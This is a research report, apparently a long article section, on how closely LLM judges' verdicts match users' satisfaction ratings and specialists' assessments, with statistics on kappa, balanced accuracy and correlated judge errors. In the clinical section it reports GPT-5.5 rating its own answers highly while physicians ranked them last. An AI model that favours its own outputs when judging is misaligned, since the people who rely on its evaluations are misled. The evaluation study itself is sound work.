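All four judges missed more than half of the dissatisfied shoppers. GPT-4o had by far the lowest agreement rate, 9 points below Gemini's, but it identified about half of the dissatisfied shoppers, while Gemini identified a third. Their balanced accuracy was almost the same. Gemini agreed with shoppers more often mostly because most shoppers were satisfied and it used that label more often.

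Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this statistic for choosing a judge, because it doesn't change when the mix of satisfied and dissatisfied cases changes. It also indicates how well a judge can detect improvement. If the judge makes both kinds of error at the same rates on two versions of an assistant, then

difference the judge reports = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

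The factor in brackets, Youden's J, is 0.23 for o4-mini. If a new version of the assistant raised the share of satisfied shoppers by 10 percentage points, the share estimated by o4-mini would rise by about 2.3 points.

Collot and colleagues also warn against the F-score, which many studies of satisfaction judges report. For the label "satisfied" it is

F = 2 × both satisfied ÷ (2 × both satisfied + all disagreements)

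The F-score for "satisfied" leaves out cases that both the judge and the person label "dissatisfied", so recognising an unhappy customer doesn't directly raise a judge's score. On the derived table, o4-mini's F-score is 0.82, while a judge that labels every case "satisfied" gets 0.87. An F-score like the 0.8 that Fin reported for its product is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which label it refers to and how common that label was.

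### Rank correlation

Many judges return a score instead of a yes or no, and researchers then often report a rank correlation. It measures how closely the judge's ordering of the cases matches people's, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version replaces every score with its rank and correlates the ranks. Kendall's version takes the share of pairs of cases that the judge and people order the same way, subtracts the share they order in opposite ways, and adjusts for ties.

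Trendyol's labels have only two values, but agreement can still be measured on pairs. According to the derived table, when one satisfied and one dissatisfied shopper are chosen at random, o4-mini labels both correctly in 34% of pairs, reverses them in 11%, and gives both the same label in 55%. Over all the replies, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are both 0.23. They match kappa here because the judge and the users called nearly the same share of replies satisfactory.

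With finer scores, the rank correlation can be perfect even when the judge never gives the same score as the user. Suppose five users give scores of 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2, and the judge gives 4, 4, 3, 3 and 1. The order is identical, so the rank correlation is 1. But none of the scores match, and if a score of 4 or more counts as satisfied, the satisfaction rate is 80% according to the users and 40% according to the judge. Han and colleagues describe a less extreme case, in which a judge scores 0.3 points too low throughout and reaches an ordinary correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

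### Where judges and shoppers disagreed

The reasons for dissatisfaction differed even more than the verdicts.

| Reason given for dissatisfaction | Users | GPT-4o | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 62.3% | 37.4% | 45.1% | 45.7% | 59.1% |
| Misleading | 14.2% | 62.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 39.2% |
| Unclear | 15.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Irrelevant | 7.8% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

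Most users who gave a reason said the reply was incomplete. Three of the four judges mostly gave "misleading" as the reason, and none gave "unclear" for even 1% of the replies they failed. Türkmen and Keleş attribute the judges' emphasis on misleading replies to the retrieved material, which let the judge detect false statements that the shopper couldn't. They warn that a team guided only by the judge would work on factual accuracy while its customers mainly wanted fuller answers.

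Each column also covers a different set of replies, because it includes only those that one judge, or the users, rejected. Users disliked only 40% of the replies that o4-mini failed. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from differences in which replies were rejected, and the published figures don't show how often a judge and a shopper rejected the same reply for different reasons.

Agreement was worst when the search had found only weakly related material. Shoppers were satisfied with 61.1% of those replies, while the judges rated 35% (GPT-4o) to 53% (Gemini) of them satisfactory. Agreement rates fell to 50–58%, and kappa to 0.06–0.16. For these replies, the same derivation gives o4-mini a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 64%, compared with 82% and 42% overall. A judge's error rates can therefore differ greatly between kinds of question.

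Türkmen and Keleş conclude that users' ratings are unreliable on these questions because users can't see the source material. That is a good reason to trust the judge about correctness, but a shopper who believed a wrong answer and gave it a thumbs-up was still satisfied at that moment.

Seller questions were difficult for a different reason. Several sellers may offer the same product, and the right answer about delivery or packaging depends on which one the shopper is buying from. The kappa for Claude, the best judge overall, dropped from 0.27 to 0.17 on these questions.

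Some shoppers also typed requests that the assistant can't pass on to the seller, such as asking for an item in red. The prompt told the judge to reward a refusal. Gemini and Claude rated about 88% of the replies to such requests satisfactory, while 73.7% of users were satisfied. GPT-4o and o4-mini had the same instruction but didn't overestimate satisfaction like this, so the prompt alone can't explain the gap.

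Users were satisfied with short replies more often than long ones (80.3% versus 66.6%), while GPT-4o passed about 65% of both.

### Agreement between people as a benchmark

A kappa of 0.23 might mean that the judge is poor, or that nobody could tell from a question and a short reply whether the shopper was satisfied. One way to find out is to have several people label the same cases and measure how well they agree.

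*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement between a judge model and legal specialists using kappa. Language models played the mediator and the parties in disputes taken from real Chinese civil cases, and the judge, DeepSeek-V3, rated the parties' satisfaction with the outcome on a five-level scale. Three legal specialists independently scored 50 of the simulated mediations. The judge's kappa with the specialists was 0.358, and the specialists' average kappa with one another was 0.344.

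A kappa of 0.358 is only "fair" on the 1977 scale, but the specialists agreed no better among themselves. The judge did much better on questions that the specialists also found easier. Its kappa was 0.519 on how far the parties had reached agreement, compared with 0.529 for the specialists, and 0.672 on how likely the dispute was to end up in court, compared with 0.613. This suggests that the low kappa for satisfaction is due more to the question than to the judge's ability to follow a mediation.

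However, the comparison is biased in the judge's favour. Chen and colleagues compared the judge with the majority vote of the three specialists, but compared the specialists with each other in pairs. A majority vote is more reliable than a single verdict, because one specialist's odd verdict gets outvoted. Suppose each specialist answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and yes and no are equally common. Two specialists then agree with a kappa of 0.36, while a judge that is also right 80% of the time would reach 0.48 against the majority vote of three. By that standard, a judge at 0.358 is somewhat worse than one more specialist would be. This is only a rough guide, because the real scale had five levels and the specialists' errors were surely not independent. With only 50 cases, the difference between 0.358 and 0.344 is too small to be meaningful.

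*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) makes the comparison between a judge and human annotators fairer by measuring both against the same reference. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the judge or that annotator agrees better with the others.

The test requires the same people to label every case, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each case, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement within the panel before and after, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that handles more than two raters. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than a tenth. If three people reach an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the panel that includes the judge must reach at least 0.56. Repeatedly resampling the cases shows whether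 a pass could be due to chance, and about 100 cases are often enough.

Omar and colleagues ran 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. The judges passed the test in 35% of the model-dataset pairings with the standard prompt, and in 47% when each used the prompt that suited it best. The researchers recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that people's judgments have too little in common for a judge to reproduce.

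Human agreement varies widely with the question. When Han and colleagues had three trained annotators check answers against a correct reference answer, the annotators' average kappa was 0.80, more than twice the kappa for satisfaction with a mediation. A judge with a kappa of 0.35 would therefore be close to human level when rating satisfaction with a mediation, but far below it when checking answers against a reference.

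Vague instructions can also keep human agreement low. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled political texts themselves and had 13 models do the same. In one task, the three researchers' agreement had an alpha of about 0.27. After they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha rose to 0.64, and most of the recent models also came closer to the humans. If a company's raters can't agree on what "satisfied" means, the company should probably clarify the definition before replacing the judge.

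Trendyol's study has no human benchmark, because only one shopper rated each reply. The researchers could have shown other people the same text and asked them to guess the shopper's rating. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.23 and 1 a better judge could close.

### When judges agree with each other

Türkmen and Keleş recommend having several different judges vote, alongside direct feedback from users. Even if three models from three companies all say that a customer was satisfied, they may be making the same mistake. Two judges that always said "satisfied" would agree 100% of the time. At Trendyol, all the judges read source material that shoppers never saw, so they could easily agree that a reply was misleading when the shopper had been happy with it.

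In the mediation study, the judge models agreed with each other more than with the specialists. On satisfaction, kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.56 between pairs of judge models and from 0.23 to 0.36 between judge models and specialists.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such shared errors matter. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

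effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would have been right in practically every such case. The panel as a whole was barely more accurate than its best member, and on two further datasets it was less accurate.

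Stronger models still tend to make errors on the same cases. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

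Consistency between two runs of the same judge is even weaker evidence that it agrees with people. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but clearly favoured answers because of their position in the prompt.

Disagreement between judges is more useful than agreement. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed much more often on texts that human readers also disagreed about. A company that can have people read only a few hundred conversations can start with the ones on which its judges disagree, though it also needs a random sample to catch the errors that the judges share.

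## How well judges predict what users themselves report

At Trendyol, always answering "satisfied" would have agreed with shoppers more often than any of the four judges did. Several studies from 2026 compare other, mostly newer judges with users' own reports in customer support, a general chatbot and a research tool. Most of these judges do better than guessing but still miss many dissatisfied users, partly because the text often doesn't contain what the user was reacting to.

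### Support conversations

Two of the studies come from Dimension Labs, a company that sells this kind of scoring, and both used the company's platform. In the first, Potteiger used GPT-5.4 to predict customer satisfaction from 1 to 5 in 70,450 support conversations from the fundraising platform. The model had the messages but no waiting times or ticket data. Customers had rated 3,911 of these conversations, giving 2,755 a 5 and only 355 (9.1%) a 3 or less. The model's scores correlated with the customers' ratings at 0.47.

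The judge agreed with customers 91% of the time on whether a conversation was satisfactory, about as often as if it had always answered "satisfied". It recognised 97% of satisfied customers and 31% of dissatisfied ones. When it flagged a customer as dissatisfied, it was right 51% of the time. Potteiger treats a low rating as the thing to detect, so the paper reports the 97% as specificity and the 31% as recall. In the Trendyol calculation, the equivalent figures were sensitivity and specificity, respectively.

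These percentages correspond to about 216 flagged conversations, roughly 110 of which had a low rating. The judge missed about 245 other dissatisfied customers. It classed about 94% of the customers who left a rating as satisfied, compared with 91% based on their own ratings.

The judge gave a 4, just above the cut-off, to many of the dissatisfied customers it missed. About 20% of the customers it scored 4 had left a low rating, compared with about 3% of those it scored 5. Together with the totals, these figures imply that it gave roughly 800 customers a 4. If a company also treated a 4 as a warning, it would identify about three-quarters of the dissatisfied customers instead of a third, but it would have to review around 1,000 conversations instead of 216, and only about 27% of them would have a low rating. These are estimates from rounded figures, and a company would need to check any new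 cut-off on new conversations.

Potteiger mainly aimed to compare the satisfaction score with sentiment analysis, which labels the tone of a customer's messages. GPT-5.4's tone labels had a correlation of 0.36 with customers' ratings. They caught nearly as many dissatisfied customers as the satisfaction score did (30%), but only 29% of the customers they flagged had left a low rating. Asking the judge about satisfaction instead of tone therefore mainly reduced false alarms.

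The second study, *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026), used GPT-4.1, an older model, to score 8,880 chats and phone calls about one brand of a global consumer-goods company, apparently a maker of pet food. Customers had rated 432 of the chats, which an automated assistant handled, and the judge gave 385 of those an overall score. The correlation between the judge's scores and the customers' ratings was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.71). For a smaller group of customers who had answered a longer survey after the contact, the correlation was 0.54 on 81 cases (0.37 to 0.68). Hong and Potteiger don't report how many ratings were low, so the judge's sensitivity and specificity are unknown.

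On the survey cases, the judge gave exactly the customer's score 59% of the time and came within one point 94% of the time. On the chats, it matched the customer's score in only about 69 of 385 cases (18%), scoring 176 lower than the customer did and 140 higher. In 83 chats (22%), it was off by at least two points, enough to change the verdict by turning a 5 into a 3, for example.

### Why 0.81 and 0.91 don't count

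Hong and Potteiger also report a correlation of 0.81 after excluding conversations where the judge's score differed from the user's by three points or more, and 0.91 after excluding those where it differed by two or more.

These figures can't validate the judge, because the rule for leaving out a conversation depends on the customer's rating, which the judge is supposed to predict. The rule therefore can't be applied to conversations without a rating. It would also make a useless judge look good. Suppose customers' ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5 and a judge picks its scores at random, so the correlation is 0. Dropping every conversation where the score misses the rating by two points or more would remove nearly half of them and raise the correlation to about 0.82.

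Hong and Potteiger acknowledge that this isn't validation, and that a revised prompt would have to show the improvement on ratings that weren't used to revise it. They still write in their abstract that 0.65 "understates the alignment", but 0.65 is the figure to use.

### Separate scores for agent, outcome and effort

GPT-4.1 also scored how satisfied the customer was with the agent, the outcome and the product, and how much effort the customer had to put in. The agent and outcome scores each had a correlation of 0.64 with the customer's rating, almost as strong as that of the overall score. The correlation was 0.56 for product satisfaction and −0.54 for effort, where the sign is negative because more effort goes with lower satisfaction.

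Combining the five scores didn't predict customers' ratings any better than the overall score alone. On the 284 chats that had all five, the overall score correlated with customers' ratings at 0.67 and the composite at 0.65. The overall, agent, outcome and effort scores were nearly interchangeable, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94 in absolute value. Part of this overlap is real, since a contact that goes well tends to go well in every respect. But the model gave all the scores in response to a single prompt, which may have made them more consistent with each other.

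Narrower questions did improve predictions in LLM-Rubric, where a network learned from people's ratings how to weight the answers. Hong and Potteiger used a simple composite, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from learned weights. The survey offers only limited support for their argument that the separate scores are still useful for explaining why a customer was dissatisfied. The outcome score correlated at 0.45 with customers' answers on whether the company had solved their problem, but the product score had almost no correlation (0.06) with their willingness to recommend the product.

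### Single answers from a general assistant

*UXBench* (Mengze Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), written with Tencent's assistant team, is the widest test of judges against users' feedback. It tested 26 models on 2,000 answers from a popular Chinese AI assistant, half of which had satisfied the user. Each model read the conversation only up to and including the answer, then predicted whether the user was satisfied.

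Users rarely click "dislike". The researchers found 65 dislikes in a sample of 40,000 sessions, so they looked for behaviour that often accompanies a dislike. A user might repeat or rephrase the question, complain, dismiss the answer, or reply too fast to have read it. They counted a reply as too fast if it came within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character. A language model then checked the matches. Repeats and rephrasings made up 93% of the negative signals in the sample. If the test cases have a similar mix, most of the "dissatisfied" labels are inferences from behaviour, and some will be wrong because people also rephrase questions they worded badly the first time.

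The researchers then had one model propose examples of failure and another score them for credibility and other qualities, and kept only the high-scoring examples. This filtering probably removed many cases in which the user's dissatisfaction would surprise a reader, so everyday feedback may be harder to predict than the test suggests.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
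| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.1% | 61.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 65.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 55.7% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 49.3% | 70.4% |
| Hunyuan 3 Preview | 95.6% | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.7% | 11.6% | 55.6% |
| Hunyuan 3, trained on user feedback | 82.1% | 72.4% | 77.2% |

All 26 models recognised satisfied users more reliably than dissatisfied ones. DeepSeek V3 classified almost all users as satisfied. Newer models were often much better at recognising dissatisfied users. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 37% of them, version 4.6 52% and version 4.7 62%. Judges released since then may do better still.

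The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 come from its high-effort setting, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. With less reasoning, it recognised only 50% of dissatisfied users. Hong and colleagues tried several prompts on five models, and only one consistently helped. It told the judge to first infer the user's knowledge, goals and mood, and it raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Rating scales and quality rubrics made the strongest judges worse at recognising dissatisfied users. Specificity fell to 43–59% with rating scales and 20–42% with rubrics. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted thumbs-up ratings less well when it had to assess response quality first.

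The last row of the table is a judge that the researchers trained on about 17,000 answers that users had liked or disliked. It's based on Tencent's Hunyuan 3, whose preview version was right 64.3% of the time without this training, so the training evidently helped. Its overall accuracy is only 1.9 percentage points higher than that of Claude Opus 4.7. It recognises dissatisfied users 11 points more often, but satisfied users 7 points less often.

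### Personalised research reports

Feedback from other users may help less when an answer is tailored to one person. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) presents MyScholarQA, a tool that writes literature reports for researchers. It infers a profile of the user from papers they choose, proposes ways to tailor the report, and writes it after the user has edited the proposals. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer-science researchers made 1,044 judgments of the profiles, proposals and reports, and liked 73% of what they saw.

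The complaints were sorted into types, such as a proposal that was too narrow or a report that was too vague. Four off-the-shelf language models then predicted whether the user had liked each output. The judges had the same material as the user, plus a definition of the possible complaint and six examples. For every output that a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, one chosen because it was similar in style to the disliked output. Always answering "liked" is therefore right 67% of the time. None of the four judges did significantly better than that on any type of complaint. Giving them fewer examples, or simply asking whether the user would be satisfied, didn't help.

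This doesn't prove that the judges were guessing. A judge that recognised 70% of the liked outputs and 60% of the disliked ones would also be right 67% of the time, and a company could still learn something from its verdicts. The outputs also looked similar, which made the test harder than ordinary use. But a judge with that accuracy would be little help in telling whether a particular user liked a particular answer.

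Simulated users proved misleading at an earlier stage of the project. Balepur and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the papers of invented users and asked whether it preferred proposals tailored to those users or generic ones. It chose the tailored proposals in 91% to 95% of comparisons. In a pilot, five real users liked each kind about 60% of the time. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, but they clearly didn't share the judge's strong preference.

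### Why the results differ

The correlation between the judge's scores and users' ratings was 0.65 for consumer goods and 0.47 for fundraising, even though the fundraising study used the newer model. One likely reason is that the ratings for consumer goods varied more. When most users give the same rating, a judge has to detect small differences to achieve a high correlation. On the fundraising platform, 70% of ratings were 5s and the average was about 4.5. The average for consumer goods was probably near 3.6, because the judge's average for customers who gave ratings was 3.6 and its errors in the chats nearly cancelled out.

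In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who had afterwards answered a survey about how well the conversation went. The highest correlation with the participants' answers was 0.32, from Phi-4-Multimodal using the audio. The highest from transcripts alone was 0.28, from Qwen3.5-27B. But when the researchers paired the most successful conversations with the least successful ones, the two models scored the more successful conversation higher in 94% and 90% of pairs, respectively. For more ordinary pairs, the figures were 66% and 63%.

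Even the 94% is less impressive than it seems, because always picking the longer conversation was right in 83% of those pairs. Conversations between strangers are also very different from support chats, and larger models might do better. Still, a company should be wary of a validation that compares only very satisfied customers with very dissatisfied ones.

The judges also had different evidence. In the two support studies, they read the whole conversation, including any thanks or complaints from the customer, and GPT-4.1 was prompted to give more weight to how the conversation ended. In UXBench, the judges read only up to the answer. Wang and colleagues also had their judges assess single answers, and without personal information the best judge reached a correlation of only 0.21 with users' ratings.

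The share of dissatisfied users also affects the results. Users were dissatisfied in half of the UXBench cases, compared with 9% on the fundraising platform. If Claude Opus 4.7 kept its UXBench error rates on a service where 9% of users were dissatisfied, only about 36% of its predictions of dissatisfaction would be correct. Although it was much better than GPT-5.4 at finding dissatisfied users, it would agree with users 87% of the time, less than the 91% achieved by always answering "satisfied".

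These studies differ in several respects at once, so they can't show how much each factor contributes. Their correlations and accuracy figures also can't be used to rank the judge models.

### What a transcript leaves out

Judges are much better at predicting how onlookers will rate a conversation than how the user will. Bodhwani and colleagues had three lay raters read and score 150 simulated customer-service conversations. The raters' scores correlated with those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at about 0.85 and 0.83, close to the raters' agreement with one another. Onlookers and judges work from the same text, whereas a real user also knows what they expected, how long they waited and how the problem affected them.

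Expectations seem to explain many of the judge's errors in the consumer-goods study. Hong and Potteiger read all 83 chats in which GPT-4.1 was off by at least two points. In 44 of them its score was too low, and 29 of those involved a problem that the assistant hadn't solved but had recorded or passed on. For example, a customer whose order had arrived with a large bag missing got only a promise to follow up. The judge predicted a 2, but the customer gave a 5.

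In the other 39 chats, the judge's score was too high. Most often (23 chats), the conversation was smooth and courteous but the assistant didn't do what the customer wanted. For example, one customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg bag, and the assistant kept offering general guidance. The judge predicted a rating of 4, but the customer gave a 1.

It's easy to find such explanations when both scores are known. Hong and Potteiger suggest a separate score for whether the customer's task was completed, but they haven't tested it. Simply training the judge to score unsolved problems more generously wouldn't be enough. On the fundraising platform, a polite customer couldn't get a refund for a donation that had gone through twice. The customer called the experience "a definite run around" and gave it a 1, while GPT-5.4 had predicted a 4. The text alone may not show whether a customer will be satisfied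 with a promise.

A plain transcript doesn't show how long a customer waited for a reply. Some customers mention delays, and GPT-4.1's effort score correlated at −0.40 with customers' survey ratings of the speed of service. But many customers never mention delays. In UXBench, the time before the user's next message was one of the signs of dissatisfaction, and the judge didn't have that information.

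**Personal taste.** Excessive length was the most common fault in the UXBench answers that left users dissatisfied, at 34%, compared with 11% for factual errors. Readers differ on how long is too long. One MyScholarQA user wanted the tool to highlight whole sections of a report, while another wanted only the key numbers. People also use rating scales differently, which is partly why a user's past ratings helped so much in Wang and colleagues' study.

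Users are sometimes dissatisfied for reasons only they know. About 8% of the complaints about MyScholarQA's profiles concerned statements that were true of the user's papers but didn't matter to the user. Of the rejected proposals, 13.5% were rejected because the user didn't believe the tool could carry them out.

A customer may leave a chat happy because the assistant has promised a refund, then become angry a week later when it hasn't arrived. A later survey can capture that change, but neither the judge nor a rating given at the end of the chat can. This may be one reason why GPT-4.1's correlation was lower for the survey (0.54) than for ratings given in the chat (0.65). However, the two groups contained different customers, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap could also be due to chance.

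Users also give some ratings by accident. One customer in the consumer-goods study called the assistant very helpful but gave it a 1, explaining that they had "wanted to press something". A judge that predicted a 5 would not really have been wrong about this customer's satisfaction.

The Trendyol study had no human benchmark, but Hong and colleagues included a small one. Three people with more than three years' experience in customer-service call centres each read 50 UXBench cases, half of them from dissatisfied users, and predicted the user's feedback. They were right 68%, 74% and 66% of the time. They recognised 72% to 76% of the dissatisfied users, more than any untrained judge did, but were worse than the best judges at recognising satisfied ones.

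Each of these percentages is based on only 50 cases and could easily be off by ten points. They still suggest that the best judges are about as good as experienced people at guessing a stranger's reaction from text. The trained judge may be somewhat better, so the text probably contains a few clues that people overlook.

A company can give the judge some of the missing information: the time of each message, the customer's earlier ratings if there are any, whether the customer came back with the same problem, and whether the promised refund was paid. None of these studies tested a support judge with all of this information, so nobody knows how much it would raise the correlation.

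## How judges compare with specialists in expert domains

When a judge predicts users' ratings, the information it lacks is mostly information that only the user has. When it decides whether medical or legal advice is sound, it may instead lack knowledge that every specialist in the field shares.

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with specialists in dietetics and mental health. In each field, ten specialists and GPT-4 chose the better answer in each of 25 pairs. When the prompt told GPT-4 to act as an expert, it agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. With a plain prompt, agreement was 64% and 60%. One pair in 25 is 4 percentage points, so the difference between the prompts may come from a single pair in each field.

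The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. GPT-4's agreement with each group was 7 or 8 percentage points lower. Lay users agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time, so a company that checked it only against lay raters would have overestimated how well it judges.

GPT-5.5, a much newer judge, also agreed with individual experts 68% of the time in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), where it compared ten pairs of research reports written by automated systems. Two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. Both figures measure agreement with a single expert, so they are comparable. Ten pairs are too few to show that GPT-5.5 is better than an expert (the 95% interval for its 68% runs from 54% to 80%), but it was not obviously worse on this task.

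### What a judge may not know

Some specialised facts are rare in the text that models learn from. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the rules for shipping dangerous goods by sea. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, always gave the correct main hazard class for a substance from memory. But it gave the correct stowage code, which sets conditions such as keeping the goods away from heat, only 51.5% of the time. A judge with the same gap can't tell a correct stowage code from a wrong one unless it can look the code up.

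A language model acting as a judge may also lack local knowledge. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese fraud case involving 50,000 yuan. National law sets a sentence of three to ten years if the amount is "huge", and guidelines in Hunan province count 50,000 yuan as huge. The court gave three years. A model that relied mainly on statutes and earlier cases missed the local threshold and recommended one to two years, which would look reasonable to anyone else who didn't know the threshold. A bank's rules on waiving fees are just as local, and a language model judging the bank's assistant is even less likely to know them.

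A professional standard also covers what an answer must include. A reply about a painkiller can leave out a dangerous interaction even if every sentence in it is true. To detect the omission, the judge needs knowledge of the interaction, and a patient without that knowledge may be perfectly satisfied with the reply.

### Clinical answers

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with six physicians on 100 questions that patients had asked through a health app. Each question had three answers, from a doctor, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and three of the physicians rated each answer. When they rated whole answers, their agreement was 0.74 for correctness and 0.71 for relevance, but only 0.24 for whether the answer mentioned risks. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as they agreed with each other. Its agreement with them on risks was also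 low.

These figures are Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance would produce each label equally often. With three labels, chance agreement is always one third, even if nearly every answer is correct. A Randolph's kappa of 0.74 therefore corresponds to about 83% agreement. If the physicians had called 90% of the answers correct and split the rest evenly between the other two labels, the same agreement rate would give a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.06. The answers were rated highly for correctness, so 0.74 doesn't show that the physicians, or GPT-4o, could reliably identify the few bad ones. Bologna and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the physicians' average rating, which gave GPT-4o a slight advantage.

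*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave newer judges a harder test. Physicians had originally put the questions to OpenEvidence, a clinical assistant. In the study, 149 physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written each answer. They rated each pair on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. Physicians who saw the same pair agreed 74% to 77% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the criteria and 0.09 on ease of verification.

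The three general models then judged the same pairs. They generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but ranked the other systems differently. Averaged over the criteria, Kendall's rank correlation with the physicians' ranking was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. The four systems form six pairs of systems, of which Gemini put about 4.4 in the same order as the physicians, Claude 3.8 and GPT-5.5 2.4. A random ranking would average 3. A panel of the models had a correlation of −0.07, no better than chance.

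Some of these errors matter little. The physicians' accuracy scores for Claude and Gemini were only 0.6 points apart on a scale from −100 to 100, so a judge that swapped the two would barely have disagreed with the physicians. GPT-5.5 made a more serious error by rating its own answers highly, when the physicians put them last on all five criteria. The judges also exaggerated the gaps between systems. A hospital could have used any of the judges to find the best of these four assistants, but not to learn how much better it was or which came second.

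OpenEvidence sent out the surveys, and about half the physicians had accounts with it. Physicians without accounts also preferred its answers, though by a smaller margin.

### Shipping rules: reviewing a verdict instead of scoring

In the shipping study, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged free-text answers about the dangerous-goods rules. To check the judge, Thomas and colleagues had it score 90 answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities and explain each score. Two specialists from NCB Hazcheck, the dangerous-goods company behind the study, then reviewed 100 of the 450 scores. They rated how far they agreed with each score instead of scoring the answers themselves, and a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 counted as acceptance. One specialist accepted 74% of the scores and the other 71%.

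Agreement can look higher when specialists review a judge's scores than when they score answers independently. A specialist who would have given an answer a 3 may see that the judge gave it a 4 for a sensible reason, decide that a 4 is defensible, and accept it. The judge's explanation can also draw the specialist's attention away from an error that the judge missed, such as a substance in the wrong segregation group.

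The specialists' ratings agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.79, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. But they were reacting to the judge's scores, and might have agreed less if they had scored the answers from scratch. The specialists agreed much less on whether the judge's explanations were precise, plausible or incorrect (kappa 0.12).

Factual accuracy was only one of the five qualities, so probably about 20 of the 100 scores concerned it. The others included clarity and conciseness, which take little shipping expertise to assess. The benchmark itself uses different labels (correct, partial and incorrect), which the specialists didn't review. Even under these conditions, which favoured the judge, the specialists accepted fewer than three-quarters of its scores.

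### Legal sentencing

Chen and colleagues asked three legal specialists to score a model's lists of the facts that should affect sentencing in 200 Chinese criminal cases, such as the amount stolen or a confession. The specialists scored each list from 1 to 10, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.64. Among the language models used as judges, Qwen3-32B's scores correlated with the specialists' combined score at 0.59, DeepSeek-V3's at 0.45 and GPT-4o's at 0.32.

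Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was trained on less Chinese legal text. If so, a company should test judges in its own language and jurisdiction before picking the one with the best general reputation. Qwen3-32B's result is encouraging, but the combined score again gives the judge a slight advantage, and the judge could still be consistently lenient despite a correlation of 0.59.

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), Llama and Mixtral models' agreement with one legal specialist on explanations of human-rights rulings reached a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4. With only 30 documents, the confidence intervals were too wide for those figures to be reliable.

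### A dental coach that no dental specialist has graded

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used recent judges on an assistant that coaches dental hygiene students. The study compared the judges only with one another and proposed grading by specialists as a later step, so it provides no evidence about agreement with specialists. It does show how much can depend on the choice of judge.

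Five judges scored the same 1,200 coaching replies. GPT-6.1 Sol gave full marks for correctness to 29% of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 54% and Gemma-4-31B to 84%. For safety, the share with full marks ranged from 47% (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 98% (Granite-4.2-30B). Only a dental specialist could determine whether GPT-6.1 Sol found errors that the others missed or was too strict.

DeShong and colleagues kept two of the three smaller judges as candidates because their rankings matched those of the two large commercial models about as closely as the large models' rankings matched each other. This is a reasonable way to decide which judges specialists should spend time on, but similar judges can share the same gaps in knowledge. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also warns against treating consensus between models as alignment with people.

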